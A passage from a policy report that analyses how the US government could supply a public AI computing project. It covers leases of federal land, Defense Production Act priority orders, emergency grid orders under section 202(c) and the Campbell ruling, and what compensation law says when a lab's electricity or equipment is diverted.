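Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the power contract, so DOE cannot complete the project alone. According to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the partners expect the gas plant and batteries to be near the federal site but have not decided where. If they build on private land, they could face the local approvals that the data center may avoid.

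Savannah River once produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. The engineering contractor Amentum is negotiating to build a 1 GW data center there with 2 GW of on-site generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The generation would start with natural gas and later move to advanced nuclear power. The NNSA, the DOE agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex, stresses that it has not awarded a final lease.

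DOE received proposals for two parcels totaling 245 acres at Oak Ridge but decided to concentrate on signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesperson said DOE had not decided whether Oak Ridge's future would include large data centers.

That leaves 245 acres a public project could use, beside a laboratory that already runs one of DOE's largest supercomputers. Paducah's developers have allotted 600 acres for 1.8 GW of data centers. At the same density, 245 acres would hold about 735 MW, or about 25 times the power El Capitan uses. But part of the land belongs to a national historical park, and the estimate doesn't include land for a power plant.

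### What the government keeps for itself

DOE's four solicitations did not include any purchase of computing, according to Perkins Coie. The Portsmouth fact sheet suggests that the campus could support scientific research and national defense, but it lists no computing reserved for federal use. Its firm commitments are that SB Energy will pay for faster cleanup and that the campus will cut its electricity demand or supply backup power to the local grid in emergencies.

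The Army has conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop a data center on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and it plans another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah with the operator CyrusOne. Both sites would have 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The developers would compensate the Army in kind and could sell their excess capacity, as CoStar News' *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports. That compensation could include facilities for the Army's own use, but the Army was still negotiating the terms.

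The Air Force wants the base to have the first right to buy electricity from a developer's dedicated power source during a grid outage, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. This would protect the base in an emergency but would not give the Air Force a share of the data center's computing capacity.

A government that wanted computing for a public project could require it in new leases, but it would have to do so before signing, while it still had something to offer. Its bargaining position also depends on demand for the land, and demand has been uneven. Companies had until May 29 to bid for land at Arnold in Tennessee, and none planned to, according to Andrew Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*.

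### Trading speed for conditions

The Institute for Progress has proposed a more demanding bargain in its *Compute in America* series. The federal government would create "special compute zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 GW, on federal land or near existing nuclear plants, coal plants that are closing, or geothermal resources. It would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, the labs and computing companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

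The institute argues that competition discourages security, because a lab that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers may fall behind one that doesn't. It therefore wants to make security a condition of faster access to energy, which it considers the most valuable benefit the government can offer. In the same bargain, the government could require labs to provide computing, or a share of their electricity, to a public project.

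The bargain's weakness is that labs can refuse it. A lab with a good private site can apply for FAST-41 coverage without accepting any security conditions. The zones would attract labs only if building there were considerably faster than building elsewhere, and any lab that accepted would also grow faster. The proposal is therefore better suited to a government that wants influence over the labs than to one that wants to overtake them.

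AI Now would prefer to keep data centers off public land. If that isn't possible, it wants Congress to require that public research institutions own and operate any data center built there. This would reserve federal sites for public computing, but AI Now says it wants research outside the "bigger is better" approach to AI. It would also bar defense work and power from oil, gas or nuclear plants, which would rule out the current power plans for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River.

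AI Now would also give communities a veto over federal data centers that draw on local aquifers or regional transmission lines. Almost any gigawatt campus connected to the grid would fall under that rule. The public project would then lose its exemption from local control, one of the main advantages of building on federal land.

Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, resemble the special compute zones and offer help with planning and grid connections. The first is at Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where ministers sought a private partner for a 100 MW data center that could grow to 500 MW. Zones can include private land, so the program depends less on state-owned land.

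British ministers also have more control over private sites than a US president does. Development in Britain generally needs planning permission, and in England a minister can take over a decision from the local council. A minister could use that power to block private labs' projects as well as to favor the public one. The minister would still have to give planning reasons that could survive a court challenge, and the labs could build abroad.

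### Would losing public land hurt the labs?

Denying the labs federal land would have little effect on their present lead. New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2 are all on private land, and even the Portsmouth campus is mostly on private land. A lab excluded from DOE sites might lose a head start on some projects, but it could usually find a private site.

Withholding federal permits could do more damage, because projects on private land can need them too. SB Energy needs its Army Corps permit for the 2,700 private acres, and in western states a power line or gas pipeline may have to cross federal land. But the Corps mainly considers effects on water and wetlands, and also applies a broader public interest test. A company could challenge a refusal aimed at its AI work in court, and many developers can redesign a campus to avoid wetlands.

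Local opposition to data centers is the best reason to think federal sites will become more valuable. SB Energy's stock market filing lists the spread of this opposition as a risk, and both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria on data centers. The moratoria do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge, and a federally owned data center could probably ignore similar bans elsewhere.

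While most of the country still allows data centers, a lab can avoid a moratorium by moving to another county. If bans spread to whole states, federal sites could be among the few places left there to start a large campus, and DOE would decide who used them. DOE would still need state approval for many of the off-site power plants and lines, and residents near Idaho National Laboratory and other sites could continue to object to them.

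## Emergency powers over electricity and equipment

A data center on federal land still needs transformers, electricity and often a new power plant, and it may have to compete with private labs for all of them. Two laws let the federal government intervene in that competition. The Defense Production Act (DPA) covers equipment, materials and money. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary temporarily direct how the grid is run.

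| | DPA Title I | DPA Title III | Section 202(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national defense need, or scarce equipment needed to maximize energy supply | A finding that industry will not meet a defense need without help | War, or an emergency such as a power shortage or a sudden rise in demand |
| Who decides | The president, or an agency acting for the president | The president makes the finding; agencies spend the money | The energy secretary |
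| What the government can do | Put some orders first; allocate scarce goods and services | Lend, guarantee loans, buy and subsidize | Order temporary connections, generation, delivery and transmission |
| Duration | Until the supplier fills the order | Until the money runs out | Temporary; 90 days at a time if the order conflicts with environmental rules |
| Who pays | The buyer | Taxpayers | Usually electricity customers |

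President Trump also declared a national energy emergency on taking office in January 2025. The declaration pushed agencies to speed up energy projects but left out wind, solar and storage, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). It did not by itself activate Title I or section 202(c), which have their own conditions for use.

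### Putting one order ahead of another

Title I lets the president put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. For example, the president could reserve part of a factory's output for one use.

The president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" to give it priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But to control the distribution of a material across the whole market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market.

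Section 101(c), a separate provision for energy, allows priority orders and allocation to "maximize domestic energy supplies", but only for materials, equipment and services that are scarce, critical and essential to work such as producing energy or building energy facilities. The president must also find that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without this authority. A transformer for a new power plant would easily qualify, but a server would not, because a data center uses energy rather than supplying it. For computing equipment, a public AI project would have to rely on the general national defense test.

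In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used Title I to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in Title I to keep masks and gloves in the country.

In March 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the Energy Department direct authority over energy contracts under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the order differently, saying it let Energy Secretary Chris Wright offer industry financial incentives. Another order, in September, let the Interior and Energy departments independently use certain DPA powers over energy, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act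 energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a Fingerlakes1.com staff report.

### A rated order from issue to delivery

Suppose DOE is building a public AI campus at Oak Ridge and needs three large transformers for the substation. The manufacturer can finish two a month and has already sold its output for the next two years.

DOE first has to confirm that the campus belongs to a program that can use priority ratings. Under DOE's regulations, most rated orders are rated DO. A few of the most urgent programs get a DX rating, which takes precedence over DO. Both take precedence over ordinary commercial orders.

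DOE then sends the manufacturer an order with the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the manufacturer must follow the federal priority rules. The manufacturer normally has a few weeks to accept or reject the order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse if it does not make that kind of transformer, or if DOE will not accept its usual terms of sale. It cannot charge DOE extra for a rated order.

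After accepting, the manufacturer has to rearrange production as needed to deliver on time. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a steel mill has to prioritize the metal for these transformers. If the manufacturer delays other customers' orders as a result, the DPA generally protects it from their claims. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

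With a rating, DOE could get its transformers as soon as the factory could build them, instead of in about 25 months, and each customer it passed would wait about six weeks longer. This would help the public project a good deal while barely slowing the labs. To hold the labs back, the government would have to fill the factories with rated orders for years or allocate most of their output. Either would also delay the utilities that buy transformers to serve homes and other industries.

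DOE can also let a private company use a priority rating, so a government could speed up a lab's campus in the same way, as the Institute for Progress has proposed.

The House bill to renew the DPA would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Trump's energy emergency would probably meet that condition for energy equipment, so the change might restrict a future president more than Trump.

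### Paying for new capacity

Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to buy and subsidies for goods the country needs for its defense. Before using section 303, which covers purchases and subsidies, the president must determine that private industry cannot meet the need in time and that federal support is the most practical remedy.

On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five of these determinations, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as covering:

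- equipment for the electric grid and the factories that supply it
- large energy projects of any kind
- natural gas, including pipelines and storage
- coal, and power plants that can run around the clock
- oil production, refining and transport

Biden had issued similar determinations in June 2022, including one for transformers and other grid components. The federation calls the 2026 determination on large-scale energy infrastructure an apparent catch-all. It could probably cover a power plant for a public AI campus.

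DOE announced several uses of the money between June and October. The coal, pipeline and transmission figures come from Roll Call, and the refinery figure from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026):

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants
- up to $150 million to expand oil refineries
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California
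- up to $50 million for transmission lines serving customers of Appalachian Power in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York

The transmission project should add about 290 MW of capacity in two years. This is less than a third of what a 1 GW campus needs, and the new capacity will serve Appalachian Power's customers in general.

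These commitments total as much as $742 million. Congress set aside $1 billion for the DPA in its 2025 budget law, and some of that may already have gone to a Pentagon deal with the mining company MP Materials. The full $1 billion would buy only about 23 MW of server capacity at the typical cost given by Epoch AI. Section 303 spending of more than $50 million on a single shortfall needs an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement during a declared national emergency.

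The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026. That would be enough for almost 700 MW of server capacity, but the Pentagon wants most of it for chemicals, minerals, munitions and other military supplies. About $30 billion of the request depends on Congress passing another budget reconciliation bill.

Title III lets an administration choose which projects to fund, a clear advantage for a government that wants to favor its own. FERC, by contrast, has to consider whether a connection rule discriminates unduly between customers. Roll Call noted that several of the October announcements took place where Republican candidates faced serious challengers. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the law has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries under presidents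 of both parties (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*).

The Defense Production Act no longer allows the government to seize property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers to control prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president could use the current law to buy equipment for a data center sooner, but not to take over a data center.

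### How long the DPA will last

Most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress renewed it, but only until December 11. The extension was in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In late November, Congress was still discussing another stopgap (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*).

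Congress now commonly extends the Defense Production Act for short periods. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The law had lapsed during October and November 2025, and also from October 1990 to August 1991. A few provisions are permanent, but a public AI project that needed rated orders for several years would depend on Congress to keep renewing the rest.

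The DPA Modernization Act would extend the law to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

The stopgap law also bars agencies from using its funds to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). DOE could therefore have the legal power to put a new public project's transformer orders first but have no money to place them.

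### Temporary orders to the grid

Section 202(c) applies during war or when the energy secretary determines that an emergency exists. The causes can include a sudden rise in demand, or a shortage of electricity, fuel, power plants or transmission. DOE can then order almost any temporary change to how the grid runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). DOE can act without a request from a utility or grid operator.

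A 2015 amendment lets power plants break environmental rules while they follow an order. It limits such orders to 90 days, though DOE can renew them as often as it finds necessary. If the companies involved cannot agree on who owes what, FERC sets the terms.

DOE used section 202(c) for 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, including 23 heat waves, storms or other weather events. The shortest order in that period let plants in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders kept two coal units in Virginia available for almost 21 months while a utility built a transmission line. DOE treats this authority as short-term help in its own regulations, and it wrote in its 1981 rulemaking that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself."

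Since May 2025 DOE has used the power in a new way, ordering seven plants in six states to stay open past their planned retirement. Six burn coal and one burns gas and oil. The grid operators do not appear to have requested these orders. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that filed a brief against DOE, put the affected coal capacity at about 4.5 GW.

### The Campbell ruling

The first of these plants was J.H. Campbell, an aging coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned for several years to close it in 2025 and replace it with other sources. Michigan's utility regulator and the grid operator MISO had approved the plan. In May 2025, days before the closing date, DOE ordered the plant to stay open.

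Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged the order. They argued that an emergency must be sudden and imminent, and that long-range planning is a job for states. DOE based its case partly on rising demand from data centers, electric vehicles and factories, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. If the courts accepted that reasoning, the growth of AI could justify emergency orders for years.

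Many legal scholars thought DOE was stretching the law. Alexandra Klass, a law professor at the University of Michigan who served as a DOE lawyer under Biden, called the orders "just illegal" in Inside Climate News's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. The article also describes the practical objection that utilities and regulators plan decades ahead and cannot do so if each administration overrides their decisions to favor certain industries.

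DOE replied in a March 2026 brief that the law lets the secretary decide when an emergency exists and that the danger need not be imminent, Utility Dive reported. It also pointed to the growing use of weather-dependent renewable power, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that the secretary need not wait for a blackout. The lawyer said Congress had left it to the secretary alone to judge "how much risk is too much risk", according to S&P Global.

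This argument has some merit. The law lists a "sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" as a cause of emergencies, and new plants take years to build. If the secretary waits for a shortage before acting, the old plant may already have closed.

On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously struck down DOE's first Campbell order. The court held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply. The risk must also call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states."

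The court relied on the structure of the law. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily, and Section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection when a state or utility asks for one. Section 202(c) comes after both, which suggested to the judges that Congress meant it as a last resort. They also noted that states have regulated power plants for almost a century. DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute," they wrote (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

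The ruling was the first defeat for the coal orders (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*), but it did not close the Campbell plant. DOE issued a seventh order for the plant on November 13 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the decision (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

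Estimates of the cost differ widely. A lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost at $43 million, according to Canary Media. In *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), Earthjustice, which represented some of the challengers, used the company's financial filings to put the cost of running the plant at more than $248 million by June. By November, the company said it had spent more than $300 million. It wants to recover its costs from electricity customers in the Midwest, and FERC is still considering how to divide them.

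### Calling on data centers' backup generators

DOE has also used section 202(c) to reduce data centers' demand on the grid. In January 2026 Wright told grid operators that DOE would order the use of customers' backup generators in emergencies. Most data centers have generators for power cuts. If a 1 GW campus could run entirely on its generators, the grid would have another gigawatt for other customers.

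Wright allowed operators to call on the generators only if they had run out of ordinary power plants, and only at facilities that were not critical. PJM and six other operators and utilities asked for such orders around Winter Storm Fern in January and February. DOE issued seven more during the summer. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much the generators had run.

The backup orders come closer than the coal orders to taking electricity from private data centers, but they apply only in emergencies and do not distinguish AI developers from other owners. The rule on critical facilities could be more useful to a government with its own project. The government might classify its own campus as critical and the labs' campuses as non-critical, so that the labs would leave the grid first in a shortage. This would protect the public project for hours or days at a time, and labs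 with enough backup power could keep working.

### Could DOE redirect a lab's electricity?

DOE's 2025 and 2026 uses of the DPA and section 202(c) added supply or protected the grid. None of them transferred power from one AI developer to another.

Section 202(c) lets DOE order the "delivery" of electricity and temporary connections, so DOE might try to use it to make a utility connect a public campus or supply the campus ahead of a lab. But in the orders it has published since 2000, DOE has never even required a power plant to reduce its output. Under the Campbell ruling, DOE would also have to identify an immediate risk of serious harm from a shortage. The goal of overtaking the labs would not meet that test, and connecting another gigawatt of demand would make a shortage worse.

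DOE would have a better case during a real shortage, when someone has to decide which customers to cut. It could argue that the public campus did essential defense work. War would make this easier, because DOE could then use section 202(c) without finding that an emergency exists. The government used the section 22 times in connection with the Second World War, more than for all other causes before 2000 combined.

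An unlawful order could still do damage before a court struck it down. The court ruled on the first Campbell order almost 16 months after DOE issued it. If the largest AI data center kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than fourfold in that time. But Consumers Energy did not ask the court to strike down the order, and joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs. A lab that lost its electricity would start losing revenue at once, so it would have a strong reason to ask a judge to suspend the order during the case.

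## Contracts and compensation when committed power is redirected

If a judge let an order stand, the lab would next ask for compensation. How much it could recover would depend on what it owned. A company that says it has "secured" a gigawatt may own a power plant, or may only have a contract with a plant's owner or an agreement with the local utility.

### What "secured power" can mean

In a power purchase contract, a power plant's owner promises to sell some or all of the plant's output, often for ten years or more. Many contracts that technology companies sign are purely financial. Under these, the plant sells its electricity on the market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. Redirecting the plant's output would not cut off the company's data centers, which get their electricity from the local utility.

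A utility service agreement covers the supply of electricity to the campus. It usually excuses the utility if it cuts supply to obey a government order. A connection agreement gives the campus the right to draw power at one point on the grid, up to a set limit, but does not include the electricity. The lab often pays for the substation and new lines, though the utility normally owns most of them.

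| The lab holds | A diversion order would | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A power purchase contract | Send the plant's output to another customer | Refund of advance payments; probably nothing for the lost bargain |
| A utility service agreement | Cut the supply to the campus | No bill for undelivered power; a complaint to the state commission |
| A connection agreement | Give the campus's grid capacity to someone else | A complaint to FERC or the state commission; perhaps repayment for upgrades |
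| A lease | Remove the lab from the site, or leave it there without power | Compensation if the government takes over the site; a weaker claim if it only cuts the power |
| A power plant | Take the electricity the plant produces | The market value of the electricity |

In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the United States does not owe damages as a contractor when its "public and general acts as a sovereign" interfere with the contract. The plaintiff had bought silk from the government and lost a profitable resale because a federal railroad agency stopped silk shipments. A lab leasing DOE land could therefore lose its power under a general emergency order and have no claim against its landlord. An order aimed at that lab alone would be harder to describe as general.

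### Niagara water and Pittsburgh steel

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Two cases from the First World War show that compensation depends heavily on the kind of property.

The closest precedent for diverting a lab's electricity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931). The Niagara Falls Power Company owned a canal that could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water per second from the Niagara River. International Paper had the right to draw 730 cubic feet per second of that water for its mill. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce, and an official explained that the order was meant to cut off the paper company's water. The mill went without water from February 7 to November 30, 1918.

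The government let the power company sell the electricity to a list of private firms doing war work and used none of it itself. The power company gave up its own claim to payment. When International Paper sued, the government argued that it had taken nothing and that Congress had not authorized the order. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected these arguments, writing that the government had exercised its power without difficulty "until the time comes to pay for what it has had."

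The Court held that the government owed the paper company compensation. A government that redirected a lab's electricity to a public AI project would owe the lab compensation on the same basis, even if private contractors ran the project.

Eight years earlier, in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), a buyer had lost its claim for compensation. Omnia had a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company of Pittsburgh at well below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire 1918 output of steel plate and told the company not to honor the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

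The Court agreed that a contract is property, and that the government must pay if it takes one. But it held that the government had taken only the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform, so the contract was "not appropriated but ended." The justices worried that otherwise the government would owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts after taking over railroads, shipyards and factories.

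The harm does not easily explain the different results. International Paper and Omnia each lost something they needed because of an order to their supplier, and both orders were aimed at them by name or by contract. The cases differ because New York law treated International Paper's right to the canal's water as real estate, while Omnia had only Allegheny's promise to deliver steel that did not yet exist. Holmes wrote that International Paper owned its share of the water as fully as the power company owned the rest. Even so, three justices would have denied International Paper any payment.

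An ordinary power purchase contract looks much more like Omnia's, because it is a promise to deliver electricity that the plant has not yet generated. A lab could improve its position by buying a share of the plant, or perhaps by leasing it.

A third case, *Brooks-Scanlon* (1924), concerned a ship that the government requisitioned while it was under construction. The government took over the buyer's place in the contract, including the benefit of the buyer's payments and of prices far below the current market. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract rights. So if DOE assigned a lab's cheap power contract to a public project, it would probably owe the lab money. If DOE instead requisitioned the electricity from the plant's owner and paid a new price, it would probably owe the lab nothing, so a careful government lawyer would choose the requisition.

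The plant's owner could even gain, because under *Omnia* it receives just compensation instead of the contract price. If the lab had locked in $55 per megawatt-hour and the owner were compensated at a market price of $70, the owner would gain $15 per megawatt-hour and the lab would lose its below-market rate.

### Could the lab sue its supplier?

If the government used the DPA, the lab would probably have no claim against its supplier either. Section 707, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, protects anyone from damages for acts "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the law, even if a court later finds the order invalid. DOE's own priority rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous Provisions*, repeat this protection.

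Title I of the Defense Production Act could apply directly to electricity. An executive order gives the energy secretary the title's priority powers over "all forms of energy," as Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explained in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Department of Energy could therefore try to place a priority-rated order with a power producer. Levin noted that the government can also give priority to a contract between two private parties, so it would not need to be the buyer.

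A lab could have nobody to sue, because Section 707 would give the supplier immunity and the government would argue under *Omnia* that it had ended the contract without taking it.

The immunity has limits. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a Supreme Court brief that it covers only claims from customers whose orders the priority displaced or delayed. In *United States v. General Dynamics Corp*, a pollution case summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter, a court refused to extend it to Clean Air Act violations. A power producer that blamed a rated order for an unrelated failure to deliver would still owe damages.

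The protection would survive a lapse in the DPA. Congress exempted section 707 from the law's expiry date, and suppliers can keep filling rated orders they already have, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Agencies cannot place new rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably still issue orders under existing ones. So a diversion already under way could continue if Congress let the DPA expire on December 11.

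Section 202(c) contains no equivalent general protection against contract claims. A supplier that obeys an emergency order to send power to the grid would have to rely on a contract clause excusing nonperformance caused by government action, which most power contracts have, or on the general rule that nobody has to perform a contract that the law has made impossible.

### The protection for negotiated power contracts

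A government might instead ask FERC to rewrite a lab's contract. The *Mobile-Sierra* presumption, named after two 1956 Supreme Court decisions, makes that difficult. FERC must presume that the rate in a freely negotiated wholesale power contract is just and reasonable, and can change it only if the contract seriously harms the public interest.

In *Morgan Stanley Capital Group v. Public Utility District No. 1* (2008), the Court applied the presumption to contracts signed at very high prices during California's electricity crisis. Buyers could not get out of these contracts merely by showing that prices had since fallen. A public AI project that wanted a private lab's electricity would have an even weaker argument, because it would not be a party to the lab's contract.

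The *Mobile-Sierra* presumption protects only some labs, because it covers contracts that FERC regulates, and most data centers buy retail power under state rules. State commissions can generally revise retail terms. A standard connection agreement may also fall outside the presumption, because the customer accepts the grid operator's usual terms instead of negotiating its own. In June 2026 FERC asked operators to avoid disrupting existing deals, which gives these customers some protection, but FERC could change its policy. The presumption restrains FERC, not DOE, so it would not by itself stop an order under section 202(c) or the DPA.

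### Rules that make a campus less useful

A government could hurt a lab without taking any electricity, by limiting how much power AI data centers can use or refusing to let an existing campus grow. Courts usually decide whether such restrictions are takings by the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was not a taking, partly because the owners could still run the station at a profit.

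Courts applying *Penn Central* consider how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of action the government took. A lab that lost most of its power for years would suffer a serious economic loss. Its expectations would carry less weight if it had accepted non-firm service, or if the law already allowed curtailment when it built the campus.

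The government's purpose would also matter. A limit on every large customer during a shortage looks like ordinary regulation. If officials cut off one lab and gave its power to the government's own competing project, a court would be more likely to find a taking. But owners rarely win under *Penn Central* unless their property has lost most of its value.

A lab still waiting for power would have a much weaker claim, because it has no electricity for the government to take and an application for a connection is usually too uncertain to count as property. Denying the labs new power would therefore cost the government far less in compensation than cutting off operating campuses.

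### Whether a president could order a seizure

A president needs legal authority to divert electricity, even if the government offers to pay for it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that neither the Constitution nor any law gave Truman the power to do so.

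At that time the president could still requisition property under Title II of the DPA, which expired the following year. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it and complained that the procedure was too slow. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has never restored Title II.

This history would weaken a president's legal case for requisitioning a lab's power plant today. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and a court could read the end of Title II as Congress's decision to withdraw the requisition power. The government would reply that it was using the allocation power in Title I, which Congress has kept. That argument would be stronger for an order to sell electricity than for an order to hand over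 the plant.

War would improve the government's position. The 1917 order at Niagara relied on a 1916 law that let the president place compulsory orders with companies in wartime. Congress has kept a version of that power for use when the country is at war or war is imminent.

### Stopping an order or waiting for payment

To have a court stop the order, the lab would have to argue that the government had no authority to issue it. If the lab sought compensation, it would normally be accepting that the government had that authority and arguing that it now has to pay. Courts generally will not block a lawful taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward.

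The lab would normally challenge a DPA order in federal district court. To challenge an order under section 202(c), it would first have to ask DOE to reconsider and could then go to a federal appeals court. In either case, the lab could ask the court to suspend the order until it ruled. The court would consider how likely the lab was to win and whether the lab would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair. The lab could argue that no payment would restore a lost lead in AI. The government would cite national security, which courts give considerable weight.

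*Youngstown* shows how quickly courts can act. The Supreme Court ruled less than eight weeks after Truman's order, but the government kept control of the mills until then because an appeals court had suspended a lower court's ruling against the seizure.

Compensation takes much longer. Most large claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the owner has six years to sue. International Paper waited 13 years from the order to the Supreme Court's ruling. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission sued in 2005 over temporary flooding caused by a federal dam. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that temporary flooding can be a taking, but an appeals court did not uphold the commission's award until the end of 2013.

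The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim for compensation if the owner already has a case pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. A lab that sued in a district court to stop the order might therefore have to finish that case before it could seek compensation.

### One gigawatt for a year

Suppose the government diverts 1 GW from a lab's campus for a year. If the campus would have drawn that much around the clock, it loses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Assume electricity sells for $70 per megawatt-hour and the lab's power contract, if it has one, sets a price of $55.

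This estimate assumes that 1 GW supports 800 MW of servers, with the rest going to cooling and other equipment. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware cost $24 billion. If it is useful for five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $4.8 billion.

| Claim | Calculation | Amount | Would a court probably allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the lab's own plant | 8.76 million × $70 | $613 million | Yes |
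| Lost savings on a power contract | 8.76 million × $15 | $131 million | No, if the government dealt only with the supplier |
| Idle chips | $24 billion ÷ 5 | $4.8 billion | No |

The lab's strongest claim to compensation is for electricity from its own plant. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes part of a farmer's raisin crop, just as it must when it takes land. Courts would probably treat the lab's electricity the same way.

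The idle chips are worth nearly eight times as much as the electricity, but courts usually treat such losses as a consequence of the taking, not as property taken. *Omnia* states broadly that the law gives no remedy for "consequential loss or injury resulting from lawful governmental action."

The lab would have one good reply in *International Paper*, where the lower court found that the shutdown cost the mill $304,685.36 in direct overhead. That was the cost of keeping the mill idle, which is much like the cost of owning chips that cannot run. But the Supreme Court did not say that this was the right amount to pay. The lab could also cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), in which the Court required payment for the lost value of a laundry's customer routes. The Army had taken over the whole laundry, so the case would help most if the government seized the data center along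 with its power.

Compensation of $613 million would be less than 2 percent of the roughly $35 billion cost of building a campus that could use the electricity. Even if a court added the full $4.8 billion for the chips, the total would be about 15 percent of that cost. The money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for claims against the United States, so the president would not have to ask Congress for it first. The lab could lose a year of computing and wait many years for payment.

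## Gas turbines and transformers in short supply

A government could take the large gas turbines and transformers a lab needs to power its next campus, instead of taking the lab's electricity. The turbines drive the generators in new gas plants, and the transformers connect plants and data centers to high-voltage lines. Manufacturers have already sold several years of future output of both. But many of the factories are abroad, and a lab that can't get a large turbine can often use other equipment.

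### How the machines work and why output grows slowly

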